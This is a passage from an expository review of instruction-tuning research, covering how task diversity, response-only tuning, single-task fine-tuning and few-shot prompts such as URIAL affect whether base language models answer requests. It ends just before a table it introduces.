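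*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) separates the number of tasks from the number of examples per task more clearly. It collected 1,616 tasks, trained T5 models on up to 757 of them and tested the models on tasks from other categories. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score, which measured overlap with a reference answer, by about the same amount. Using more than 64 examples per task brought no further improvement, so the extra tasks probably did not help just by supplying more examples. A smaller T5 model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter one trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

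When Google expanded the FLAN collection to more than 1,800 tasks in 2022, it found a similar pattern with T5 models. Performance on tasks in the training mix peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, but in all except the smallest model, performance on academic questions outside the mix kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

If tuning taught only a disposition to answer, adding new tasks should stop helping long before a model has seen hundreds of them. The continued gains more likely come from skills that carry over between tasks, or from a better understanding of instructions.

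There is also evidence that training on many tasks doesn't guarantee generality. On the Super-NaturalInstructions test, T0 scored 32.3, barely above its untuned base model (30.2) and a trivial program that copied an example answer from the prompt (28.5). A model of the same size trained on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks scored 62.0. The researchers suspect that T0 did badly because its training prompts were in a very different style. If so, T0 had learned to follow instructions mostly in the style it was trained on.

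Despite these complications, *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites these studies as establishing that instruction diversity matters. It also describes newer methods that vary the wording of prompts during training so that a model depends less on any one phrasing. That goal is different from handling new tasks, which may be why extra templates helped FLAN so little.

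### Learning to rewrite strings

Adding a new task to an ordinary tuning set also adds new subject matter, and the new responses may differ in quality. To avoid this, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, used an artificial task in which every instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of letters. The model receives the letters to find, the letters to replace them with and the string to change. With the rule "iss → art" and the string "mississippi", the correct output is "martissippi", because the rule applies only to the first match.

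They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, with no pretraining, on a fixed total of a million examples. If *I* is the number of different rules and *S* the number of strings per rule, then

$$I \times S = 1{,}000{,}000$$

so 200 rules get 5,000 strings each and 100,000 rules get only ten. The researchers then tested each model on 100,000 examples with rules that it had not seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, however many strings they saw for each. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with a handful of strings per rule. The change was sharp and came at around 400 rules.

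Because the total amount of training data is fixed, a model trained on more rules has fewer examples of each, so any improvement must come from the variety. The quality of the answers is also constant, since a program generates them and all are correct.

Memorisation is a likely reason for the failure below 300 rules. With 200 rules, a model can do well in training by learning to swap "iss" for "art" whenever "iss" appears, without using the replacement letters given in its input. With thousands of rules, the general procedure of finding the first string and replacing it with the second becomes easier to learn. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) presents related theory about models that learn from examples in their prompt. When tasks are diverse, the model first learns the structure they share and then learns their differences much faster. This can let it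 generalise even to regions that had zero probability in training. Experiments with GPT-2 agreed with the theory.

Zhang and colleagues give the figure as both 400 and 500, and it depends on the variety of the strings as well as the rules. In one experiment, they varied how many times the letters to be replaced occurred in each training string, then tested on strings with between one and 20 occurrences.

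| Occurrences in the training strings | Accuracy, 500 rules | Accuracy, 1,000 rules | Accuracy, 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| A mix of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 62% | 94% | 94% |

With 500 rules, varied strings made the difference between almost complete failure and moderate success.

In another variant, some rules did not apply to the input. For example, "canada" does not contain "iss", so a model given the rule "iss → art" should return the word unchanged. Zhang, Wang and Charton's *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports that models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged, which was correct only when the rule didn't apply. Models trained on more than about 400 rules handled both cases. Results were similar whether the rules that didn't apply made up 10% or 50% of the training data.

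Real tuning sets contain far more of some requests than of others, so Zhang and colleagues also made some rules much more common than the rest. Models trained on 10,000 or more rules were hardly affected. With 1,000 rules, performance dropped steeply once the distribution became too uneven. They explain that many rules had become so rare that the model was in effect learning from fewer than 500.

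A large number of rules is still not enough if they are all alike. The researchers restricted the rules to strings with one kind of pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated groups ("abcabc") or mirrored groups ("abccba"). Models trained on long patterns of one kind never generalised to rules with shorter patterns. Training on both repeated letters and repeated groups did not help. Only models trained on all three kinds generalised, and they needed far more than 500 rules. This result is the closest parallel to FLAN, which gained from new datasets and task types but not from new wordings.

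### Why pretraining changes the result

These thresholds probably don't apply to the instruction tuning of a pretrained model. The small GPT-2 models had to learn from nothing what it means to apply a rule, and the variety of rules was the only thing that made the general procedure a better solution than memorisation. A base model has usually learned the procedure already, so tuning only has to make the model use it. A few examples may be enough for that, and they may not need to be varied. (Single-task fine-tuning tests that possibility directly.)

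Zhang and colleagues note that most pretrained models can already replace strings accurately, so it would be hard to tell whether a good score came from tuning or pretraining. They therefore gave Llama-2-7B a harder task: replace a word and encrypt the new word by shifting each letter along the alphabet. If the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by one, the model should write "eph". They tuned the model on 40,000 sentences. With few different instructions, it was correct only on sentences that had nothing to replace, and it improved as the instructions became more varied.

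So a pretrained model can also need diverse instructions, at least to learn an unfamiliar operation. But the models that failed at encryption gave wrong answers rather than no answer, so their failure is not evidence that a pretrained model needs diversity to answer.

### Mixing general instructions into code and reasoning data

Zhang, Wang and Charton's *Only-IF* (2024) extends the work to ordinary tuning data, again keeping the total number of examples fixed. The researchers tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 20,000 coding examples, and it averaged 64.2% on four coding benchmarks. Replacing 2,000 of these examples with general instructions from Alpaca raised the average to 67.1%, slightly more than the 66.4% it reached with 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 lowered it to 64.5%. Some variety therefore helped even on coding tasks, but when more of the coding examples were replaced, the model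 got too little practice at code.

They then tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and replaced part of it with examples from Alpaca or OpenOrca, which cover a broader range of instructions.

| Training data | Total examples | IFEval | Average without instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract only | 20,000 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| Half UltraInteract, half OpenOrca | 20,000 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
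| Half UltraInteract, half Alpaca | 20,000 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| UltraInteract only | 80,000 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| Three-quarters UltraInteract, one quarter OpenOrca | 80,000 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity. That is clearly true for IFEval, where four times as much reasoning data made no difference and general instructions helped a great deal. It is less clear for the other tests, where the mixed sets did better at 20,000 examples but had lost their advantage at 80,000, so most of the lasting benefit was in compliance.

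These experiments are also less controlled than the ones with strings. Replacing UltraInteract with OpenOrca changes the style, length and quality of the responses as well as the variety of the instructions. General instructions may also be closer to IFEval's prompts than mathematics problems are. The researchers' test with algebra rules has fewer of these confounds. They gave Mistral-7B a rule such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and asked it to apply the rule inside a longer expression. Among models trained on 50,000 examples in total, those trained on more rules did better on rules they had not seen.

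### Answers in other languages

Researchers can also hold the content of a tuning set constant by translating the same examples into several languages. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, using 4,640 examples from LIMA and OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They translated the examples into eleven languages and tuned Google's PaLM 2-S, which was pretrained on hundreds of languages, on one language at a time.

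All twelve models followed instructions to some extent in the other eleven languages. A larger PaLM 2 model compared each model's responses with those of a model tuned entirely in the test language, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. The model tuned on English had the highest average. The model tuned on Hindi had the lowest, but still scored over 30 in nine of the eleven languages. All the models consistently replied in the language of the instruction. A model tuned only in Hindi that replies sensibly in Italian has learned something more general than how to respond to Hindi requests, and its Italian must have come from pretraining.

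When the researchers replaced about 40 of the English examples, or 1%, with examples spread over the other languages, scores in those languages rose significantly. In a second experiment they used only six languages for tuning, and 1% of multilingual data also helped in the six languages that were absent from it. With the total number of examples fixed, scores in unseen languages rose to close to 50 as the number of tuning languages increased from one to four. Adding more languages did not seem to help.

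The disposition account predicts this early plateau. Once the tuning set contains a few languages, the model's behaviour no longer seems tied to any one of them. Apart from translation errors, the quality and content of the examples were nearly constant, so better data can't easily explain the effect.

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, found a similar pattern in models with mostly English pretraining. They tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,200 conversations, then replaced 200 English ones at a time with conversations in another language. GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of the responses. Grades in most other languages rose significantly when the researchers added a second language and levelled off at three languages. Grades were not substantially higher for languages in the tuning set than for languages outside it.

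Part of this improvement is that the model replies in the right language more often. Kew and colleagues automatically gave the lowest grade to any response in the wrong language, so a good answer in English to a German question counted as a failure. Llama 2 had more trouble matching the language of the question after English-only tuning, whereas Shaham and colleagues saw no such problem with PaLM 2. They suspect the reason is PaLM 2's more multilingual pretraining. If they are right, a model needs less diversity in tuning when pretraining has already covered the behaviour well.

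Pretraining also limited what the models could say. Greek, Hindi and Icelandic were probably very rare in Llama 2's pretraining data. Multilingual tuning gave the model a disposition to answer in these languages, but its answers, which looked convincing at first, were mostly nonsense. Shaham and colleagues found no significant correlation between transfer and the amount of pretraining data in a language, but they had chosen their languages from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data.

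### Measuring diversity in recent tuning sets

A count of tasks or languages is a crude measure of diversity, because two tasks may be nearly identical. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) proposes NovelSum, a score that combines the distances between examples in a set with the density of information around them. For models tuned from Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, NovelSum correlated more strongly with performance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval than earlier measures did. Selecting data to raise the NovelSum score also worked well. However, both benchmarks rely on judges, so the gains may not reflect better accuracy.

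Variety in the responses may matter as much as variety in the instructions. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) measures both at the levels of meaning, topic tags and individual tokens, in sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples. Larger sets generally gave better models, but some smaller sets, chosen for variety in the tokens of their responses, beat larger, less diverse ones. This complicates the usual explanation that a model generalises because it has seen many kinds of instruction. The two kinds of variety are hard to separate in ordinary data, since different instructions usually call for different responses.

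*DIVE* (2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of diversity with quantity, using models that work with software tools. The researchers either increased the number of domains from one to four, keeping the total at 12,000 automatically generated examples, or added examples without adding domains. Models trained on the more diverse sets consistently did better on unfamiliar tasks and tools, even against models trained on up to 48,000 less diverse examples. At larger sizes, more data of the same kind made performance worse on most of these tests. Reinforcement learning after the tuning raised scores by 4.6 points with one domain, and by more as the number of domains grew.

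Diversity therefore still has an effect when experiments control for dataset size, both in small artificial experiments and on current tasks. Fewer experiments control for quality. The ones that do this best are the string-rewriting experiments, where every answer is correct, and those with translated examples, where the content stays the same. DIVE's examples all came from one automated process, which probably kept their quality fairly similar. But in comparisons that mix existing datasets, such as the ones with code and reasoning, some of the apparent benefit of diversity could come from better or more suitable responses.

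Developers now build tuning data with far more variety than any of these experiments tested. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes about 1.08 billion instructions generated from pretraining documents with 4.3 million templates, none of which accounts for more than 0.09% of the total. According to the paper's fit, however, ten times as many documents yield only about 74% more distinct templates.

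## Experiments that leave out the instructions or train on a single task

To test whether a model needs varied instructions during tuning before it will answer requests, Hewitt and colleagues tuned some models without instructions and others on a single task. In most cases, the models still answered a range of requests. Those tuned without instructions came close to ordinary instruction-tuned models. Those tuned on one task were much worse, but most still responded to requests unrelated to their training.

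### Training on responses alone

Response tuning is fine-tuning on responses with the instructions removed. Hewitt and colleagues kept the usual markers for the user's and assistant's turns but left the user's turn empty. In the notation used earlier for instruction tuning, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{RT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{\theta}\left(r^{(j)} \mid \varnothing\right)$$

where ∅ is the empty string. Ordinary instruction tuning could teach a model that the user's text is a request rather than a pattern to continue, and it could also teach what good responses look like. Response tuning can directly teach only what good responses look like. It can't teach which response belongs to which instruction, because every response in the training data follows the same empty turn.

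According to the blog post by Hewitt and colleagues, Hewitt expected the experiment to produce a "nonsense model". It began in another project, as an extreme case of poor instructions that Hewitt wanted to make sure didn't work.

The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on only the responses from LIMA's 1,030 examples. They compared these models on AlpacaEval with versions tuned on both the instructions and the responses, and averaged the results over five training runs.

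| Base model | Win rate with no tuning | Win rate after response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

A win rate doesn't separate answering from quality, but a rough calculation limits how often the response-tuned model can have failed to answer. Suppose that the instruction-tuned model always answers, that the judge always prefers an answer to a non-answer, and that the two models are equally good whenever both answer. If the response-tuned model fails to answer a fraction *f* of the prompts, its win rate is

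$$W=\frac{1-f}{2}$$

A win rate of 43.3% then gives an *f* of about 13%. The true figure is probably lower, since some losses must come from answers that were merely worse. So the response-tuned Llama very likely answered at least six prompts in seven, even though it was tuned without any prompts.

One possible explanation is that the responses revealed the instructions. A response that opens with "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects to create carbon offsets" nearly restates the question. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to find 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrite them without the restatement. Response-tuned OLMo-7B still won 43.3% of comparisons against a model instruction-tuned on the rewritten data, though the results varied more between training runs. Renaming the "user" and "assistant" markers also made little difference, lowering Llama's win rate from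 43.3% to 41.8%.

### Why a base model can know the right response and not give it

If response tuning doesn't teach the link between instructions and responses, the base model must already have it. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues devised a response-ranking test. They drew two instruction-response pairs at random from Alpaca's training data, (*x*, *r*) and (*x′*, *r′*), and checked whether the model gave the right response a higher probability than the other one:

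$$p_{\theta}(r \mid x) > p_{\theta}(r' \mid x)$$

A model that ignored the instruction would pass the test half the time. The base Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, instruction tuning did not improve either model's ability to match a response to its instruction.

The test is fairly crude because it compares the probabilities of whole responses. A long text nearly always has a lower probability than a short one, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A short response to the wrong instruction can therefore get a higher probability than a long response to the right one. This probably helps explain why even the tuned models fall well short of 100%, and it may also mean that the base models' scores understate how well they match responses to instructions.

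A base model can pass this test and still not answer, because the test compares only two responses, and both may be far less likely than some text that isn't a response. For example, given the request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model might assign a probability of 90% to a request for a cake recipe, 9% to a tiramisu recipe, and 1% to an explanation of the moon landing. It would pass because the tiramisu recipe is more likely than the explanation, but it would most likely produce the request for a cake recipe.

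Now suppose that response tuning makes everything that looks like a response 100 times more likely relative to everything else, whatever the instruction. The weights of 90, 9 and 1 become 90, 900 and 100, which gives the tiramisu recipe a probability of 83%. The training added no information about tiramisu or about which response fits. It only made both responses more likely than the other text, and the recipe still ranks above the other response because of pretraining. Real training won't raise all responses equally, but this example shows how a model could learn to answer requests without seeing any.

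More recent work has found a similar gap between what a base model can do and what it does when someone asks it a question. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models can track where things are as they move during a story. Instruction tuning improved OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 percentage points on open-ended questions about the story. It did not improve their scores on an implicit test of the same ability, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The paper concludes that tuning helped the models express the ability in a question-and-answer format without improving the ability itself.

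*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also supports the idea that a small push is enough. In its experiments, a smaller tuned model supplied an occasional word such as "Sure" when the base Llama-3-70B was uncertain. These words narrowed the base model's range of likely continuations to one typical of tuned models.

### What the instructions add

Instruction tuning still did better than response tuning in both of Hewitt and colleagues' comparisons, so models must learn something from the instructions, most likely attention to detail. Another team's models, also trained on responses alone, responded appropriately to a wide range of instructions and were almost as helpful as instruction-tuned ones. But the response-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B met only 69% of the detailed requirements in its prompts, compared with 77% for the instruction-tuned version.

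This is a gap in compliance more than in answering, which makes sense because a model trained on a 50-word summary without its instruction can't learn that the user had asked for 50 words. It therefore isn't trained to adjust its responses to such details. LIMA had a similar weakness before its developers added six examples with layout requirements.

The same team's models also learned to refuse unsafe requests when the training responses included refusals. The training didn't show which requests had led to those refusals, so the models' ability to tell when a refusal was appropriate must have come from pretraining. The simple account of response tuning covers refusals too, since training makes them more likely in general and the base model already gives them a higher probability after a dangerous request than after a request for a recipe.

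Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the instructions rather than removing them. They tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models on about 123,000 examples, and in some versions of the data they deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8% on MMLU after tuning on intact instructions and 66.0% after tuning on only damaged ones. It scored 58.4% on grade-school maths in both cases.

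These results are weaker evidence than they look. Most kinds of damage affected only about a quarter of the words in an instruction, so a reader could usually still work out the request. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B also did about as well as the tuned model, scoring 65.8% on MMLU and 56.3% on the maths problems, so these tests can't reveal much about what the instructions contributed. They are better suited to the main question Alajrami and colleagues were studying, which was whether training on damaged instructions helps models cope with badly written prompts.

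### Stripped definitions and misleading examples

Kung and Peng (2023) had earlier asked how much of an instruction a model uses during training, in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They worked with the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, in which each prompt contains a definition of the task, one or more worked examples and the input. Most of their experiments used a T5 model with 770 million parameters.

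They stripped the task definitions of everything except the permitted answers. For example, one task asks the model to choose which of two middle sentences makes a short story incoherent, and its full definition explains this at some length. The stripped version reads "Label: 1. Label: 2." Free-text tasks usually had no list of permitted answers, so for these they removed the whole definition. Models trained and tested with stripped definitions did almost as well as models with the full ones.

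A second experiment kept the definitions but replaced the worked example with a misleading one, whose answer had the right form but was wrong. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. With 200 or more, the models trained on correct examples performed slightly better.

In these two experiments, however, Kung and Peng never removed both sources of information. The prompts with stripped definitions still had two worked examples, from which a model could often guess the task, and the prompts with misleading examples still had a full definition. Kung and Peng came closer to removing both with T0's training data, whose prompts have no worked examples. They kept only the permitted labels for classification tasks and removed the instruction entirely for free-text tasks. They trained and tested a 3-billion-parameter model this way, and it scored 60.7, almost as much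 as with the full prompts (61.9). So a model can often do without both a definition and examples, presumably because the input and the permitted answers are enough to suggest the task.

Their most useful result comes from classification tasks, where a model must choose from a fixed set of labels. They compared the tuned model with a program that picks one of those labels at random.

| System | Replies that are a permitted label | Correct replies |
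|---|---|---|
| T5, untuned | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5, tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice among the labels | 100% | 42.6% |

The training set had 756 tasks, so one example per task gives a smaller set than LIMA's. Training on those examples more than tripled the share of correct replies, but the tuned model was no more accurate than guessing. Nearly all of the gain could have come from learning to reply with a permitted label. With 200 examples per task, the model reached 52% accuracy, which suggests it learned more than which labels were permitted.

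This affects how to interpret older experiments that measured only correctness. T0, for example, had barely beaten its untuned base model on the Super-NaturalInstructions test. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's replies to the classification tasks were permitted labels. When they forced it to choose a permitted label, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%. The T5 model they had tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions itself reached 47% under the same restriction. T0 had the skill, and much of its apparent failure came from not replying in the required form.

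Kung and Peng's broader suggestion that tuned models may learn "superficial patterns" rather than how to follow instructions goes further than the evidence. They repeated the experiment with LLaMA-7B, which scored 59.2% on the classification tasks after training with full definitions and 56.6% after training with stripped ones. But Alpaca-7B, which was trained on 52,000 varied instructions but not on these tasks, relied on the definitions more. Its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when it was given stripped definitions. A model can therefore use a definition even if training on this benchmark doesn't require it to. Kung and Peng also acknowledge that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, which they did not study.

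### Training on a single task

Response tuning removes the instructions but keeps LIMA's varied, well-written responses. Those responses may be what matters, because they show the model good answers across many subjects. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with single-task fine-tuning, in which the requests and responses are all of one narrow kind. They tuned the same two base models separately on each of five datasets and again compared each tuned model with the version tuned on LIMA.

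| Task | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code from a short description | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Worked solutions to grade-school maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from the names of dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

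Training on four of the five tasks raised the win rate well above the base model's. The models also did not simply repeat the trained behaviour. When Hewitt and colleagues asked how US states got their names, the poem-tuned model explained in prose that the names generally come from geographical features or early settlers. The recipe-tuned model answered with a hyphenated list of states, formatted like the ingredient lists in its training data. In the blog post, Hewitt reports that a maths-tuned model asked for tiramisu mostly gives a normal-looking recipe.

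These results fit the disposition account, which implies ordinary answers, much better than the format account, which implies replies in verse. They are also hard to reconcile with the topic-knowledge account, since poems contain nothing about the naming of states.

The answers could still be wrong. One of the single-task models answered that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent and Georgia after "the King of Georgia". One would expect such errors if the training had made the model answer questions without teaching it more facts.

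### Why chess failed

The chess-tuned models replied to almost everything with a chess game. When asked about the names of the states, one wrote a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is partly because chess games begin in very few ways. A large share of the training responses started with "1. e4", so the models learned to give that opening a very high probability whatever came before it. The researchers always took the most likely next token, and after "1. e4" the most likely continuation is another move.

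A predictable opening can't be the whole explanation, because every recipe also began the same way, with a hyphen. But almost nothing except a chess game begins with "1. e4", whereas a hyphen can introduce a list about anything, so the recipe-tuned model could start with one and still answer the question.

The form of the input may also have mattered. In the other four datasets, a person could guess from the input roughly what the response should be. "Write a poem called The Phoenix and the Turtle" asks for a poem, and a maths problem ends with a question. A base model that already links such requests to suitable responses can predict the training data better just by becoming more likely to respond, and that change would carry over to other requests. The chess inputs were only pairs of player ratings, not requests, so becoming more likely to respond would have helped the model much less than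 learning how chess games start. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by adding a sentence such as "Write out a chess game between these two players" to each input and seeing whether the model then answers other questions.

Hewitt and colleagues also studied when a model's trained style carries over to new prompts. They gave the maths-tuned model the instructions from LIMA and measured how much each one resembled the maths problems, using an embedding model, which turns similar texts into vectors that lie close together. When an instruction closely resembled the maths problems, the model wrote in the style of the maths data, including its special notation for calculations. For most other instructions it wrote ordinary text, but many of these responses still ended with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the maths solutions mark their final answer.

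So the format account is partly right, since fragments of the trained format, such as the hash signs and the hyphens, can appear where they serve no purpose. But the style as a whole seems limited to the kind of prompt it was trained with, while the readiness to respond carries over to a much wider range of prompts. Hewitt and colleagues therefore warn that a company that tunes a model for one narrow purpose shouldn't assume the model will stick to that purpose, and should test it as thoroughly as a general chatbot before releasing it.

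### How much the single-task win rates show

Most of the successful single-task models had win rates between about 15% and 30%, well below 50%. Hewitt and colleagues count this as instruction following because their rule of thumb requires a win rate of only about 10%. The code-tuned OLMo-7B barely passes at 10.4%, and its results varied by about a percentage point between training runs.

A low bar is defensible if the question is only whether a model answers, because a poor answer is still an answer. But the win rate doesn't directly measure whether a model answers. Under the same assumptions as before, the poem-tuned Llama could have failed to answer up to 54% of the prompts and still reached its 22.9% win rate by matching its opponent on the rest. It could also have answered every prompt, but usually less well than its opponent. The upper limit on failures is 71% for the recipe-tuned Llama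 and 39% for the maths-tuned OLMo. The published samples look more like weak answers than non-answers, but there are few of them.

The method for choosing how long to train probably also raised the win rates. For each dataset, the researchers tried between 5 and 20 passes over the data and kept the version that did best on a separate set of 56 general instructions. This is reasonable for testing whether single-task fine-tuning can produce general answering. But a developer who wanted a good poetry model would choose the version that wrote the best poems, and that version might be less likely to discuss anything else. The win rates are therefore closer to the best case than to what developers should typically expect.

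A model can reach a similar win rate without any training. Three hand-written rules that adjust the base model's probabilities give Llama-2-7B a win rate of 24.4%, slightly above the best single-task result for that model. This makes it less surprising that such different datasets had similar effects, and it suggests that single-task fine-tuning doesn't need to change much about a model to make it start answering.

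The evidence from response tuning is stronger than the evidence from single-task fine-tuning, because response tuning's win rates are much higher and a second team obtained similar results with a newer model. No one seems to have published a replication of the single-task results with base models from 2025 or 2026. A replication would take fairly little compute, since the datasets are small. It could settle the main uncertainty by sorting the replies into answers and non-answers, as AlShikh and colleagues' classifier does, before a judge compares their quality.

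### How diversity can still be decisive

These results appear to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who call the effect of instruction diversity "decisive". In their string-rewriting experiments, models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one. Llama-2-7B, however, answered questions about the states after training on a few hundred poems.

The two groups defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted only exactly right outputs as correct, and they deliberately chose operations the model couldn't already perform. Hewitt and colleagues asked whether a judge would sometimes prefer the model's response to a better-trained model's. A judge can give some credit to an essay that wrongly says Kentucky was named after a Colonel Kent, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave none to a rewritten string with one wrong letter.

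The models that failed Zhang and colleagues' tests did respond. In the encryption task, Llama-2-7B tuned on few different instructions was right only on the 40% of sentences that contained nothing to replace. It had learned to produce a response of the right general form, which was enough to score about 40%, much as guessing among permitted labels was enough to score 42.6% in Kung and Peng's experiment. Tuning on a greater variety of instructions helped the model do what the instruction specified.

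The models also differed before tuning. The small GPT-2 models had no pretraining, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' base models could already rank responses well. Narrow training can bring out an existing link between instructions and responses, but it can't create one. Llama-2-7B was probably in much the same position as the GPT-2 models on the encryption task, since text in which someone replaces a word and then shifts its letters along the alphabet must be very rare.

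Diversity also has a visible effect in Hewitt and colleagues' results. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate is 2.4% with no tuning, at most 23.7% with a single task, 43.3% with LIMA's varied responses and no instructions, and 50% by definition with both the responses and the instructions. Most of the improvement beyond single-task fine-tuning comes with the responses, and the instructions add only a little. This fits the 2025 finding that variety in the responses may matter as much as variety in the instructions. But LIMA's responses were also better suited to general questions than Python code or poems were, and the judge may have preferred their style, so the improvement can't all be attributed to diversity.

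Even a developer who wants a model for a narrow task may want some variety in the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to apply a set of algebra rules and tested it on expressions more deeply nested than those it was trained on. With the total number of training examples fixed, accuracy rose as they replaced some of them with examples of other rules, then fell when they replaced too many. The added examples helped the model apply the original rules correctly in harder cases. They can't have been needed to make it respond, because it was already responding to this type of prompt.

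How much variety the training instructions need therefore depends on what a developer wants from the model. A pretrained model seems to need very little variety to answer at all, and sometimes a single task is enough. Meeting detailed requirements takes more, and the string and encryption experiments suggest that learning an operation absent from pretraining may take hundreds or thousands of different instructions.

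## How small a change makes a base model answer

If training on a few hundred poems can make a base model answer general questions, the change involved is probably small. To find out how small, researchers have tried to get answers without any training, by adding text to the prompt, supplying a few words of the response, and adjusting the probabilities of certain words by hand. A base model seems to need very little help to answer questions, though it needs more to answer them well.

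### Where tuned and base models differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time. They had the tuned model write a response, always taking its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

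On average over 1,000 instructions, the token chosen by the chat version of Llama-2-7B was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results. Most of the tokens that ranked lower were stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In one example, the key answer was "Chihuahua", and the base model would have chosen that word and most of the facts about the dog's size. The two models differed most at the beginning of a response and less as it went on.

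In the test that produced the 77.7%, the base model was, at every position, continuing a good response that the tuned model had already begun. After "Tiramisu is made by", almost any competent language model will go on describing tiramisu. On its own, the base model might have begun with another request and never reached those words. Lin and colleagues take the result as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it is much stronger evidence that a base model can continue an answer than that it will start one.

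The count also treats all tokens as equally important. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet it could be very hard to work out which of the other 5% of moves to change and how. The 22.3% share is also sizable, at about 45 tokens in a 200-token response.

### Prompting with a few examples

If the differences are mostly in style and come early, a prompt might supply them. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens that they placed before every question. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with example answers. The answers begin by engaging with the question, often put their points in a numbered list, and end with a short summary. One of the questions is about torturing a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines to help but offers other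 advice.

GPT-4 graded the responses for helpfulness and ChatGPT graded them for safety, both from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B scored as follows.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with labels marking the question and answer | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base model, with plainly written examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Base model, with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Official chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 |

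The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't have given the model lasting new knowledge or skills. The first row may matter most for the disposition to answer. Lin and colleagues report that base models consistently responded when given the labels alone, but without such help tended to repeat the question, invent new ones or add background. If so, URIAL helped mainly by making the answers better and safer.

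In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared base models using URIAL with their officially tuned versions on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. The tuned model had a higher average score in all nine pairs, and the gap was larger on the second turn. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 out of 10 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned version scored 8.96 and 9.03. The larger gap is probably due in part to URIAL's examples, which are all single exchanges. With two-turn examples instead, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA had the same weakness until its developers added 30 dialogues.

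They also found that much of URIAL's apparent success came from how the model's output was generated. URIAL's developers always took the most likely next token, after penalizing tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score varied much more with the settings than the tuned model's, which stayed about the same. So tuning also makes good answers more reliable. Even when a base model's most likely continuation is an answer, it may produce something else if the next token is drawn at random.

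### Prompts that contain only answers

An, Kim and Kim (2024), the second team to train models on responses alone, applied the same idea to prompting in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. To test whether the prompt needs to contain questions, they deleted the questions from a version of URIAL with four examples. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored about as well on helpfulness and safety with the remaining answers as with the full prompt, and both models did substantially better than with labels alone.

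Zhao and colleagues also tried prompts with only the questions and prompts that paired each question with the wrong answer. These are the first-turn MT-Bench scores with URIAL's three examples.

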